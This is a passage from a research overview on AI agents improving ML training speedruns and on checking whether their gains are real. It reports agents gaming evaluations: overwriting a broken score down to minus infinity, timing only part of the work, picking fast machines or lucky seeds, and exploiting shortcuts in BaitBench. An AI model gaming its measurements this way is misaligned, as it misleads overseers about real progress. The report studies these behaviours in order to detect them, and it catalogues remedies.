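| May 2024 | 45 min | 1 | Starting point |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | 1.8 | Muon optimizer |
| November 2024 | 5.03 min | 8.9 | Faster attention library |
| January 2025 | 2.93 min | 15 | Smaller batch |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | 31 | Dozens of small changes |
| June 2026 | 77.5 s | 35 | Changes found by Recursive's automated system |
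| October 2026 | 6.7 s | 403 | N-gram hints |

The last jump is by far the largest. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the network retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. Brunborg calls this a larger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. That is true as a ratio, since the time fell by a factor of 6.0, compared with 5.4 for the earlier records together. In seconds, the earlier records saved about five times as much.

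A newer contest counts training steps instead of time. The architecture and data stay fixed, and contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initialization and a few related settings. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026), a researcher at the AI company Prime Intellect, described this version as closer to research because it rewards the best method however long each step takes.

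A record from May 2026 shows how much it matters whether a contest measures training time or steps. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students added a small correction to the attention layers that removes some of the information about the current token that the network already has. The network learns how much to remove. The correction lowered the loss enough to shorten the schedule from 1,440 to 1,410 steps. On the students' machine, removing 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds, but the extra calculation added 1.09 seconds, so the run was only 0.55 seconds faster, although the full 30-step reduction would have counted in a contest measured in steps.

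### What people and agents contributed

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, which together cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a speed-up of about 31 times. In April, METR used Claude Code to go through the changes and classify the records by how deep each idea was and whether the contributor had imported it from elsewhere, adapted it or invented it.

Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. These factors have to be multiplied, since each improvement applies to a run that the others have already shortened:

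6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6 ≈ 32

This matches the total of 31 apart from rounding. Shallow and moderate ideas together account for a factor of about 21. The factors multiply, so deep ideas account for the remaining 31/21, or about 1.5, rather than the difference of 10.

Shallow ideas include upgrading a library or changing one setting, and moderate ones need some expertise to adapt. One record cut training time by 30%, mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released library for attention. Much of the early progress came from catching up with published research in this way. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, but a third of the later ones did.

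That early invention was the Muon optimizer. An update to a weight matrix can be written as G = U S Vᵀ, where S contains the update's strength in each of a set of directions. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ, which makes all the strengths roughly equal, so a few directions can't dominate. It grew out of theoretical work and experiments on an earlier speedrun with small images. The time an idea saves in the speedrun is a poor measure of its value to research. Muon cut the time by a factor of only 1.26, less than FlexAttention did, but developers later used it to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

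Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) gives the gains for three of the agents: 1.3% for Hiverge, 0.9% for Locus and 1.6% for Aster itself. Hiverge improved how the GPUs share work, while Locus and Aster improved kernels. Multiplied together, their gains save about 3.8% of the training time. The fourth agent, Station, changed the learning rate and trained on shorter sequences at first. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

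METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but they don't look very different from recent human ones, many of which also cut training time by about 1%. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. The records also don't show how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that includes those costs. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than the person with a smaller budget and worse with a larger one.

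METR first estimated what it costs humans to improve the time by 1%. Two prolific contributors said they spent about 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record from the code and discussion, which gave 10 hours per 1%. The model underestimated the time the two contributors reported, so METR multiplied the model's figure by 1.58 and arrived at about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

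This leaves out work done elsewhere on ideas that contributors borrowed, and time spent thinking about the contest in general. One contributor estimated spending roughly 500 hours on such thinking over a year. METR also left out the contributors' GPU costs, which were only $3,000 to $4,000 per person for all their records.

METR then started six agents, each running a different model, from the record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each run had 32 H100 GPUs and could cost up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made real improvements.

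| | Gain after rechecking | Horizon if 1% costs a person $1,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

At METR's preferred rate of $2,500 per 1% improvement, a person would gain 1.3% for $3,300, the same as Opus 4.8. For $10,000, a person would gain about 4%, while Opus 4.8 had gained only 1.5%. But the horizon depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of human effort, as the other columns show. The $14,400 figure is also more than the agent was allowed to spend, so it is based on the assumption that further spending would have achieved almost nothing.

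A buyer should normally stop paying for the agent before the horizon, where its total gain falls back to the human level. Most of the agent's gains come early, so some time before that point, each extra dollar starts to buy less from the agent than it would from a person.

METR explains this pattern by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. The agent quickly and cheaply picks those within reach, but running it again doesn't double the harvest because the remaining apples are too high. A more efficient setup could still make the first improvements cheaper to find. GPU experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran too many of them. But it doubts that more efficient runs would have achieved a much larger total improvement.

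The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of data loading most, which the agent found by measuring where each step spent its time. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by shortening the schedule and giving more of it to the last stage, which trains on long sequences. The maintainer rejected changes that fitted the target too closely, such as stopping at the first check that happened to reach 3.28. Much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs" and unlikely to help with other models.

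METR concluded that agents working alone had so far had a minimal effect on progress in the speedrun. It didn't test people working with agents, who might do better than either alone. METR's method also works best when human progress is fairly regular, as it had been for more than a year. Brunborg's record, which cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, was a clear exception. A cut that large would take about 178 successive gains of 1%, or 2,800 hours of work at METR's rate, yet METR estimated that the entire contest had taken 1,650 hours up to April 2026. A straight line through ordinary human records can therefore greatly understate what people achieve when one of them has an unusually good idea.

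### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

More recent models have come much closer to the human record in the contest to train in the fewest steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs with 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs, no internet access, and a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps. It was told only that a better method existed. The best human entry at the time, which the contest had not yet accepted, needed 2,600 steps.

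Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps. The share of the gap it closed is

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

Fable needed 17.1% fewer steps than the baseline, and the human result needed 21.0% fewer. To match the human result, Fable would have had to cut its own step count by another 4.6%. Prime Intellect's check was slightly stricter than the contest's, under which the same baseline needed 3,250 steps, or 40 fewer. If the human result would also need 40 extra steps to pass the stricter check, Fable closed 87% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

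These are some of the best runs in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the accompanying table of results:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
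| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, so the results come from good runs rather than typical ones. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so Fable's 35-step lead over Opus 5 at that point could be luck. Fable's final lead was much larger, partly because it ran three times as long, but Prime Intellect found that Fable and Opus 5 also led the other models when compared at equal time, number of experiments or output.

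Almost all the models found similar ideas, including better ways of rescaling gradients, limits on the size of weights and updates, a learning rate that stays high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. The models differed mainly in how they ran experiments and what they concluded from them.

Weaker models abandoned a whole group of ideas after a single bad run, or attributed a crash to an idea when their own code had caused it. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful normalization because of its own scaling bugs. Weaker models also discarded gains that were too small to set a record alone, though several combined might have set one.

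Stronger models repeated borderline experiments before deciding. After adding a change, they checked whether the earlier ones still helped and removed those that didn't. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had produced its previous record, because a new normalization had made them useless. Opus 5 retuned an optimizer setting and got a new record, since the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable ran out of single changes that helped, it began to test pairs that made the result worse separately but better together, which a greedy search would miss.

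### Why no new method appeared

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. In earlier experiments, Prime Intellect had suspected that agents relied too much on published entries. Removing internet access seemed to make the models slightly more creative, but the winning components still resembled ones in the research literature. Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether this reflected a limit of the models or of the contest.

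The contest probably explains some of it. Its code is so well tuned that a new method usually looks bad at first. The Yale students tried several optimizers that rely on slow-moving averages, but those averages need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and the students' whole run was shorter than that. They concluded that an addition only has to help, while a replacement has to beat a component that people have tuned for months. Their successful change was an addition. An agent that needs to improve its score quickly has good reason to add small corrections or adjust known methods.

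But people competing under similar pressure did invent new methods, including Muon. Deep ideas also appeared late in the contest for time, when its code was already highly tuned. One was paired-head attention, which its inventor found while trying about 30 ideas over three days, most of which failed. Agents can run far more experiments than that, so a lack of trials probably isn't the whole explanation.

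Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) tested novelty more directly. In one experiment, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had to pass a novelty check before testing an idea. Neither improved on the baseline. Without that requirement, and with access to the contest's published entries, both agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps. Claude reached 2,930 and Codex 2,950, after about two weeks, 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU-hours.

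The agents' winning recipes depended heavily on recent human work. A main component, Contra-Muon, came from another contestant's entry. Claude found it only because Claude had stopped working and looked at the new entries after Prime Intellect restarted it. Claude was idle for about 22 hours of its first session after stopping by itself. Codex rarely stopped, but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. People intervened about 100 times in all, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to correct an agent that had broken the rules or redirect one that was focusing too much on one method.

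The agents also dropped some promising ideas too early. They often tested a new optimizer without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, which can make a good method look bad. This suggests that their lack of new methods comes partly from how they test ideas. Better experimental habits might help, but they don't seem to be enough, because the August runs had them and still produced no new method.

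### Why the studies disagree

Published results for agents on the speedrun range from less than a tenth of human progress to new world records. Much of the difference comes from how the studies measured success. In NanoGPT-Bench, a benchmark by the company Intology, agents recovered 9.3% of the progress that people had made in five months. The agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs and no internet access, according to Prime Intellect. Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems, instead tried to beat the current record. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported that its system had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

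That is a gain of 2.8%, which would take a person about 44 hours at METR's rate. It isn't necessarily much better than the result on NanoGPT-Bench. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how people cut the record to 2 minutes and 20 seconds by October 2025. If an agent had recovered 9.3% of a 20% reduction, it would have saved roughly 2% of the time. The same 2% cut from the newest record would be reported as a new record.

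How much an agent saves also depends on its starting point. Opus 4.8 saved about 1.5% of the time in METR's study, but 8.3% of the steps in Prime Intellect's. METR started it from a highly tuned record that already included some agents' work, whereas Prime Intellect started it from a baseline that lacked many known improvements. GPT-5.5 also did better from the easier starting point, saving 1.7% of the steps compared with about 1% of the time. The two contests differ, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable, but matching most of the gains people have already made is clearly easier than extending the record.

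Access to human work can make an even larger difference. GPT-5.5 needed 2,950 steps in May, when it could read other people's entries, and 3,234 in August, when it couldn't. The August run was also much shorter, so access may not explain the whole difference.

Agents have also improved quickly from one model to the next. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asked agents only to reproduce improvements that people had already made. In each of its 19 tasks, the agent received the code of one record, sometimes with a hint describing the change, and had to match the speed of the next record. The best agents recovered less than half of the human speed-up. A year later, Recursive's system improved the newest record, and Fable, without hints, closed most of the gap in the contest for steps.

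Some of the later results may overstate how well agents would do on an unfamiliar problem. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named later records from memory. METR excluded those runs from its main results and found no sign that the models knew any records after its March 2026 starting point. Recursive's system started from a plain Transformer and beat the best result from a public community of people and agents using autoresearch, but Recursive acknowledges that its models may have known many of the techniques.

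Developers can also train models on the contest directly. Bakouch suggested rewarding models for beating the last speedrun record. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes training in which an agent proposes changes to the speedrun, another model writes the code, and the result determines the reward. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun. If they do, a high score could reflect practice on this program as well as general research ability.

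The human side of the comparison has also changed, since the Yale students found some of their ideas by having Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 search the literature. Their record counts as human, but an agent that competes with it is partly competing with people who use AI.

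## Checking that a measured gain is real

Some gains disappear when someone measures them again, as those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did in METR's speedrun study. The agent need not have cheated. Results vary from run to run, and a search that keeps the best of many results also tends to keep the luckiest. Other gains are repeatable but come from a badly tuned baseline, a quirk of the test data or a trick. Five checks, in this order, catch most of these problems:

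1. Rerun the new recipe on fresh random seeds.
2. Compare it with a baseline that has had as much tuning.
3. Remove the changes one at a time to see which ones matter.
4. Score the final version once on data that the search never used.
5. Read the code.

Rerunning comes first because it is simple and removes many false gains before anyone spends time explaining them.

### Selection by luck

The random seed of a training run sets the network's initial parameters and often the order of the data. Changing the seed changes the final loss slightly, a variation called seed noise. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes, as Karpathy's did, and none has any effect. Each score is then the baseline's score plus noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a single useless change will look at least 3σ better than the baseline only about once in 740 tries. But the best of 700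 will look about 3.1σ better on average. A 1-in-20 significance test would pass about 700 × 0.05 = 35 of the changes.

Autoresearch has a stricter rule, because each change must beat the best score so far. When all the scores are noise, the kth score is the best yet with probability 1/k. Counting the baseline as the first score, the expected number of useless changes that the agent keeps is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

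Karpathy's agent kept about 20 changes, and together they also sped up a larger model, so the gains can't all have been luck, though a few could have been.

A lucky score also makes later progress harder. If a useless change has scored 3σ better than the baseline, a later change with a real gain of 1σ has only a 2.3% chance of beating it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible effect lock-in. Their experiments are consistent with lock-in but don't rule out other causes.

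### Rerunning on fresh seeds

Rerunning a change on fresh random seeds tests whether its measured gain was luck, because a useless change will show zero gain on average in the new runs. The test works only if the agent can't pick which reruns to count.

In the contest for steps, Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average loss of eight runs was below 3.27859, although the target was 3.28. It chose the margin of 0.00141 so that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand attempts. A normally distributed result is that lucky when it lies 3.09 standard deviations from its mean, which gives the noise that the rule assumes:

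noise of an eight-run average = 0.00141 / 3.09 = 0.00046

noise of a single run = 0.00046 × √8 = 0.0013

The Yale students measured similar noise in the contest for time, about 0.0014 according to djdumpling.

The one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck applies to each attempt. If an agent submitted 700 recipes whose true loss was exactly 3.28, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one passed. The rule also rejects some real improvements. For example, a recipe with a true loss of 3.27859 fails half the time.

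Prime Intellect fixed both the seeds and the number of runs because models in its earlier experiments had manipulated the number of samples to pass the test. An agent that can add runs until the average falls below the threshold gets many chances to pass by luck instead of one.

Small gains take many runs to confirm. For a difference d between two recipes to equal three standard errors, each recipe needs

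n = 18σ² / d²

runs. With σ = 0.0013, a difference of 0.001 takes about 30 runs of each recipe, and a difference of 0.0005 takes about 120. Bad ideas are often much easier to recognise. The Yale students ran each idea once and dropped about a third of them at that point. One was a redesigned layer that made training 15% faster but left the loss 0.04 too high, about 30 times the noise. Most of the others went on to a test with eight runs.

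The instructions in Prime Intellect's study gave agents a slightly high noise estimate, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself. In 42, it also found that the loss changes even when the same recipe runs again on the same seed, because GPU calculations aren't exactly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than seed noise, so an agent can detect a smaller difference by testing both recipes on one seed. It still has to confirm the gain on other seeds, since a change may happen to suit the first one.

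### An equally tuned baseline

More runs don't help if the baseline is weak. An agent might try a new optimizer with fifty learning rates and compare the best result with AdamW at its default settings. The gain may reproduce every time but come entirely from tuning the learning rate.

Human researchers have often overestimated gains too. They have claimed that various optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. When Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) tuned all the optimizers carefully in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, they found smaller speedups, only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. They also found that good settings for one optimizer can be poor for another, so giving both the same settings isn't fair. Comparisons should wait until training ends, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls.

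*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists the settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, including the learning rate and its schedule, the beta constants, weight decay, gradient clipping and batch size. It recommends comparable tuning budgets for all methods. For an agent, that means giving the old recipe about as many trials as the new one, as *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* did.

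Another useful control is to test the same model twice without changing it. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained copy of an open model twice on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem. On the second test, the model solved six problems it had previously failed and failed nine it had previously solved. Most such changes came from how the server grouped requests, which slightly alters the arithmetic. Someone who had trained the model between the tests could have concluded that the training taught it to solve those six problems.

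### Removing changes one at a time

In a recipe with twenty changes, five may account for the whole gain. In an ablation, researchers remove one change, train the model again and compare the results. If the loss stays the same, they can leave that change out.

The changes can affect one another. If two of them fix the same problem, removing either one alone makes no difference, but removing both brings the problem back. It is therefore safer to delete one change and then test the rest against the shorter recipe. At 30 runs per change, twenty ablations take 600 runs, nearly as many as the 700 trials in Karpathy's original search.

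The stronger models in Prime Intellect's study ran ablations regularly and retested ideas that had failed. One late retest by Claude Fable 5 saved 31 steps.

### Scoring once on unseen data

A recipe can also suit the particular examples in the validation set, and new seeds won't reveal this because they leave the examples unchanged. The risk is much greater when the set is small. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

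The problem can almost disappear with larger validation sets. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents improve models on eight tasks, each with at least 5,000 validation examples. Scores on unseen data closely followed the validation scores, even after as many as several hundred trials. Autoresearch also validates on a large amount of text, so its searches are probably closer to this case than to Hu and Tang's.

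The final test data has to be kept out of the search, because each result that affects the next proposal reveals something about that data. The test also has to be large enough for a single estimate to be accurate. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tested a way to reuse an evaluation set safely. A small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies types of forest, in 200 rounds of up to eight proposals. The usual rule, which keeps the best proposal, accepted about 390 changes over 30 searches, but 75 of them (19%) brought no gain on unseen data. Under a stricter rule, the model learned only which proposal was accepted, if any, and proposals needed stronger evidence as the search went on. This rule accepted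 about 96 changes, all of which improved results on unseen data.

Yet the final programs were equally good, with gains of 7.04 points under the usual rule and 7.02 under the strict gate. Hu and Tang also found that stricter acceptance rules didn't improve the final result of a search. Some false acceptances are therefore tolerable for someone who only wants a better model, but not for someone who wants to know which changes work or for a company that plans to carry each change over to a far more expensive training run.

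Agents can do much more harm when they choose their own validation data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that competes in past data science contests. When its agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, the system ranked at the 57th percentile of human entrants after 24 hours and no higher after 72 hours. With a fixed split and hidden answers, it reached the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours. The paper attributes the earlier stagnation to lucky splits and faulty scoring code rather than overfitting, which previous work had blamed for similar stagnation, because choosing the final entry on data outside the search made little further difference.

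### The CIFAR speedrun

Reading the code mattered most in a 2026 experiment on another speedrun, where contestants train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one A100 GPU. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) set an early record, which had fallen to 1.98 seconds by the time of the experiment. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access.

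Only Fable beat the record, finishing in 1.828 seconds, 7.6% below the record time. Its main idea was to train on images shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, then 28 × 28, and finally the full 32 × 32. The smallest images have 56% as many pixels as the full ones, so the early steps take much less compute, though training needs slightly more steps. Contestants in ImageNet speedruns have long used this method, but no public CIFAR record had used it. Four of Fable's five attempts used some form of it. Fable's best solution also changed the network's pooling and reduced overhead on the GPU.

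Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the record, so the researchers started them from an older solution. The models cut its time by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. But the researchers had lengthened that schedule beforehand so that the first submissions would reach 94%, and part of the gain came from reversing that change. Opus had listed smaller images among its ideas but never tried them, because it wrongly assumed that the older solution already used them.

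During the search, each submission ran only 4 to 16 times. For the final comparison, the researchers ran each solution 200 times, which reduces the noise in the average to about a seventh of its level with four runs. They also separated real improvements from those that gamed the specification by meeting the task's stated requirements but not its purpose.

| Fable's best solution | Time (seconds) |
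|---|---|
| Previous record | 1.978 |
| Fable, with all the work timed | 1.828 |
| Fable, with data preparation left untimed | 1.766 |
| The same, on unusually fast machines | 1.726 |

The apparent saving was 0.252 seconds, of which 0.150 was real. The rest came from preparing the training images before the clock started and from resubmitting until the cloud service assigned a fast machine. Fable also left the GPU idle for a minute before the timed part so that it would run cooler, which saved about 0.009 seconds. Two hundred reruns would not have exposed the untimed preparation, because that saving recurs in every run. The researchers had to find it in the code and then count preparation in every solution's time.

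In its notes, Fable used the word "genuine" for improvements to the training method and the GPU code, but not for the fast machines or the rest period. It listed the prepared images among its main techniques and seems to have considered them fair. Much of the gaming began after Fable had said its work was finished and an automatic message told it to keep improving. An instruction never to stop, like the one in autoresearch, may therefore encourage gaming once an agent runs out of good ideas.

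### A score that never changes

Saponati (2026), in *research loops and self-improvement*, tested what agents do when the score is useless. The setup resembled autoresearch, but Saponati changed the locked evaluation file to always return the same number.

GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small and fast model, never noticed the problem with the evaluation, though only three of its runs were usable. GPT-5.5 sometimes noticed within five experiments, while GPT-5.3-Codex usually needed at least twenty. Both tried to repair the evaluation and then began to overwrite the reported score, which was saved by a training script they could edit. The loop accepted each lower number as an improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex reduced the score in small steps. GPT-5.5 set it to zero immediately, then to negative values and finally to minus infinity. It then returned to ordinary experiments, noting that no change could improve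 the score.

The useful response would have been to stop and report the fault. A loss can't be negative, so a one-line check would have caught the later scores, but it would have missed a false score that looked plausible. Saving the score outside the agent's files would have prevented both kinds of false score.

In another test, the evaluation returned a fixed number plus random noise. This time no agent overwrote the score, but none realised that the evaluation was broken. GPT-5.5 noticed that results varied and began trying different seeds, in effect looking for a lucky score. The noise was harder to detect than a constant score because it kept producing apparent progress.

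### Kinds of reward hacking and their remedies

Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way that doesn't achieve what the score was meant to measure. The main kinds need different remedies:

| What the agent does | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the reported score | Overwriting a constant loss | Calculate and save the score where the agent can't write |
| Uses the test answers | Training on test questions | Block access to them and compare with hidden data |
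| Moves work outside the measurement | Preparing images before the clock starts | Measure the whole job |
| Picks favourable conditions | Lucky seeds, fast machines | Fix the seeds, the number of runs and the type of machine |
| Exploits a fault in the test | Some kernels from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer | Vary the inputs and compare results with physical limits |

Protecting one part of an evaluation is rarely enough. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tests protections for the scoring code and the test data separately, because an agent that can't edit the scoring code may still read the answers. Its strictest setting combines both protections and scores the model with a clean copy of the code. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which describes a research system for walking robots, warns that agents may also narrow the validation data. The system changes only one thing per experiment and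 records the prediction and outcome on a card that can't be changed later.

Telling agents not to cheat helps much less. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small prediction tasks with a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. In one task, an agent could look up answers from near-identical training examples instead of predicting them. Two language-model judges classed 57% of the runs as reward hacking. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate from 60% to 54%.

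The 60% is open to dispute, because those agents were told only to raise the public score, not that the method had to work on new data. The 54% is harder to excuse. Hidden data exposed the problem. On the task scored by accuracy, the median drop from public to hidden data was 25 percentage points in runs with reward hacking and half a point in the others.

Cheating can also make a capability hard to measure. METR estimates how long tasks can be, measured by the time a human would need, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

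### Checking when proposals are cheap

As proposals become easier to generate, checking them becomes a larger share of the work. Suppose agents propose 10,000 changes, of which 100 help. If a test passes 1 in 20 useless changes, about 495 of them will get through, so even if all 100 good changes pass, 83% of the accepted changes don't help. A test that passes 1 in 1,000 useless changes would let through about ten, but it needs more runs to recognise the good ones. Gains also tend to get smaller as a recipe improves, and confirming a gain half as large takes four times as many runs.

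Programs can do most of this checking. They can rerun training with different seeds, tune the baseline, test the model with individual changes removed, score it on hidden data and reject impossible results. This takes GPU time but little human work. Bertran and colleagues tested an automatic check for overfitting. A new agent receives the training data and a short description of the method, but not the validation data, and tries to reproduce the result. When they gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved versions had badly inflated scores. The check flagged all 38 and 6 of the other 64.

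Automated checks need testing as well. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) tested its check on 12 changes known to be good and 8 that its researchers had designed to raise only the score. Its measure of how much of a gain is real averaged 0.93 for the good changes and 0.11 for the others. Language models can also check the code by reading it, but they are not yet fully reliable. On the BaitBench task where the data contained nothing to learn, one model judge flagged 12% of runs and the other flagged 21%.

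People still have to decide what counts as a gain. A program can time the preparation of training images, but someone must first decide to include that time in the total. In METR's study, the speedrun's maintainer made such judgements. Someone also has to choose a test that represents the model the company wants to build, which is usually far larger than the one in the experiment. People also need time to read the changes that survive. If each takes 15 minutes, the 20 from a search like Karpathy's take five hours, and those from a hundred such searches take 500 hours.

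## Deciding whether a gain on a small model will hold on a large one

A gain can pass all of these checks and still disappear on a larger model. Nearly all agents in published searches have worked on models with at most a few billion parameters, and usually far fewer, because the compute needed for a trial rises steeply with model size.

### The cost of one trial

A larger model also needs more training text. A common rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. The compute for a model with N parameters is then

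C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

so ten times as many parameters take a hundred times as much compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The cost estimates use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU. They assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of that speed and that a GPU costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 28% of peak, one GPU does about 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The table uses that speed and a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

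| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost | Runs for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One autoresearch trial | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 0.083 | $0.17 | 6 million |
| 100 million parameters | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 | $2.40 | 417,000 |
| 1 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 120 | $240 | 4,170 |
| 10 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²² | 12,000 | $24,000 | 41 |
| 100 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 million | $2.4 million | Less than 1 |
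| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 100 million | $200 million | Less than 1 |

The last row is about the size of a frontier model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

A search with 700 trials, like Karpathy's, would cost $1,680 with models of 100 million parameters, $16.8 million with models of 10 billion, and $140 billion with training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Even confirming one small gain with 30 runs of each recipe would cost $1.4 million at 10 billion parameters. Researchers can therefore search on small models but can afford to check only a few results on large ones.

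### Fitting the loss curves

A proxy test is a cheap, small experiment that researchers use to predict what a change would do in a large run. A test at one size can't reveal a trend, so the usual procedure is to train the old and new recipes at three or more sizes, with good settings at each, and fit a curve to each recipe's final losses:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. If E is the same for both recipes, the new one's compute multiplier is

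f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_new) × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

When the two values of α are equal, the last factor is 1, so the multiplier is the same at every size. The multiplier grows with compute when the new recipe has the larger α, but shrinks and eventually falls below 1 when it has the smaller α.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) gives an example of a constant multiplier. The researchers fitted curves for three optimizers and found an α of about 0.05 for each. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as a new variant, MuonMD.

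Such estimates are sensitive to small errors. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that with an α of 0.05, a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in the estimated compute. A poor learning rate at one size can therefore create a false trend. Because the formula has three unknowns, it can usually fit results from three model sizes exactly, which leaves no data to test the fit. To test it, researchers need a fourth size or a value of E from other experiments.

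### A change that wins small and loses large

Suppose an agent finds a change that helps a small model, and its developers test it at three sizes. All the numbers in this example are invented. With C in units of 10¹⁸ operations, the curves are

old recipe: L = 1.8 + 1.50 × C^(−0.090)

new recipe: L = 1.8 + 1.45 × C^(−0.085)

| Operations | Old loss (invented) | New loss (invented) | Compute multiplier |
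|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸, tested | 3.300 | 3.250 | 1.49 |
| 10¹⁹, tested | 3.019 | 2.992 | 1.30 |
| 10²⁰, tested | 2.791 | 2.780 | 1.14 |
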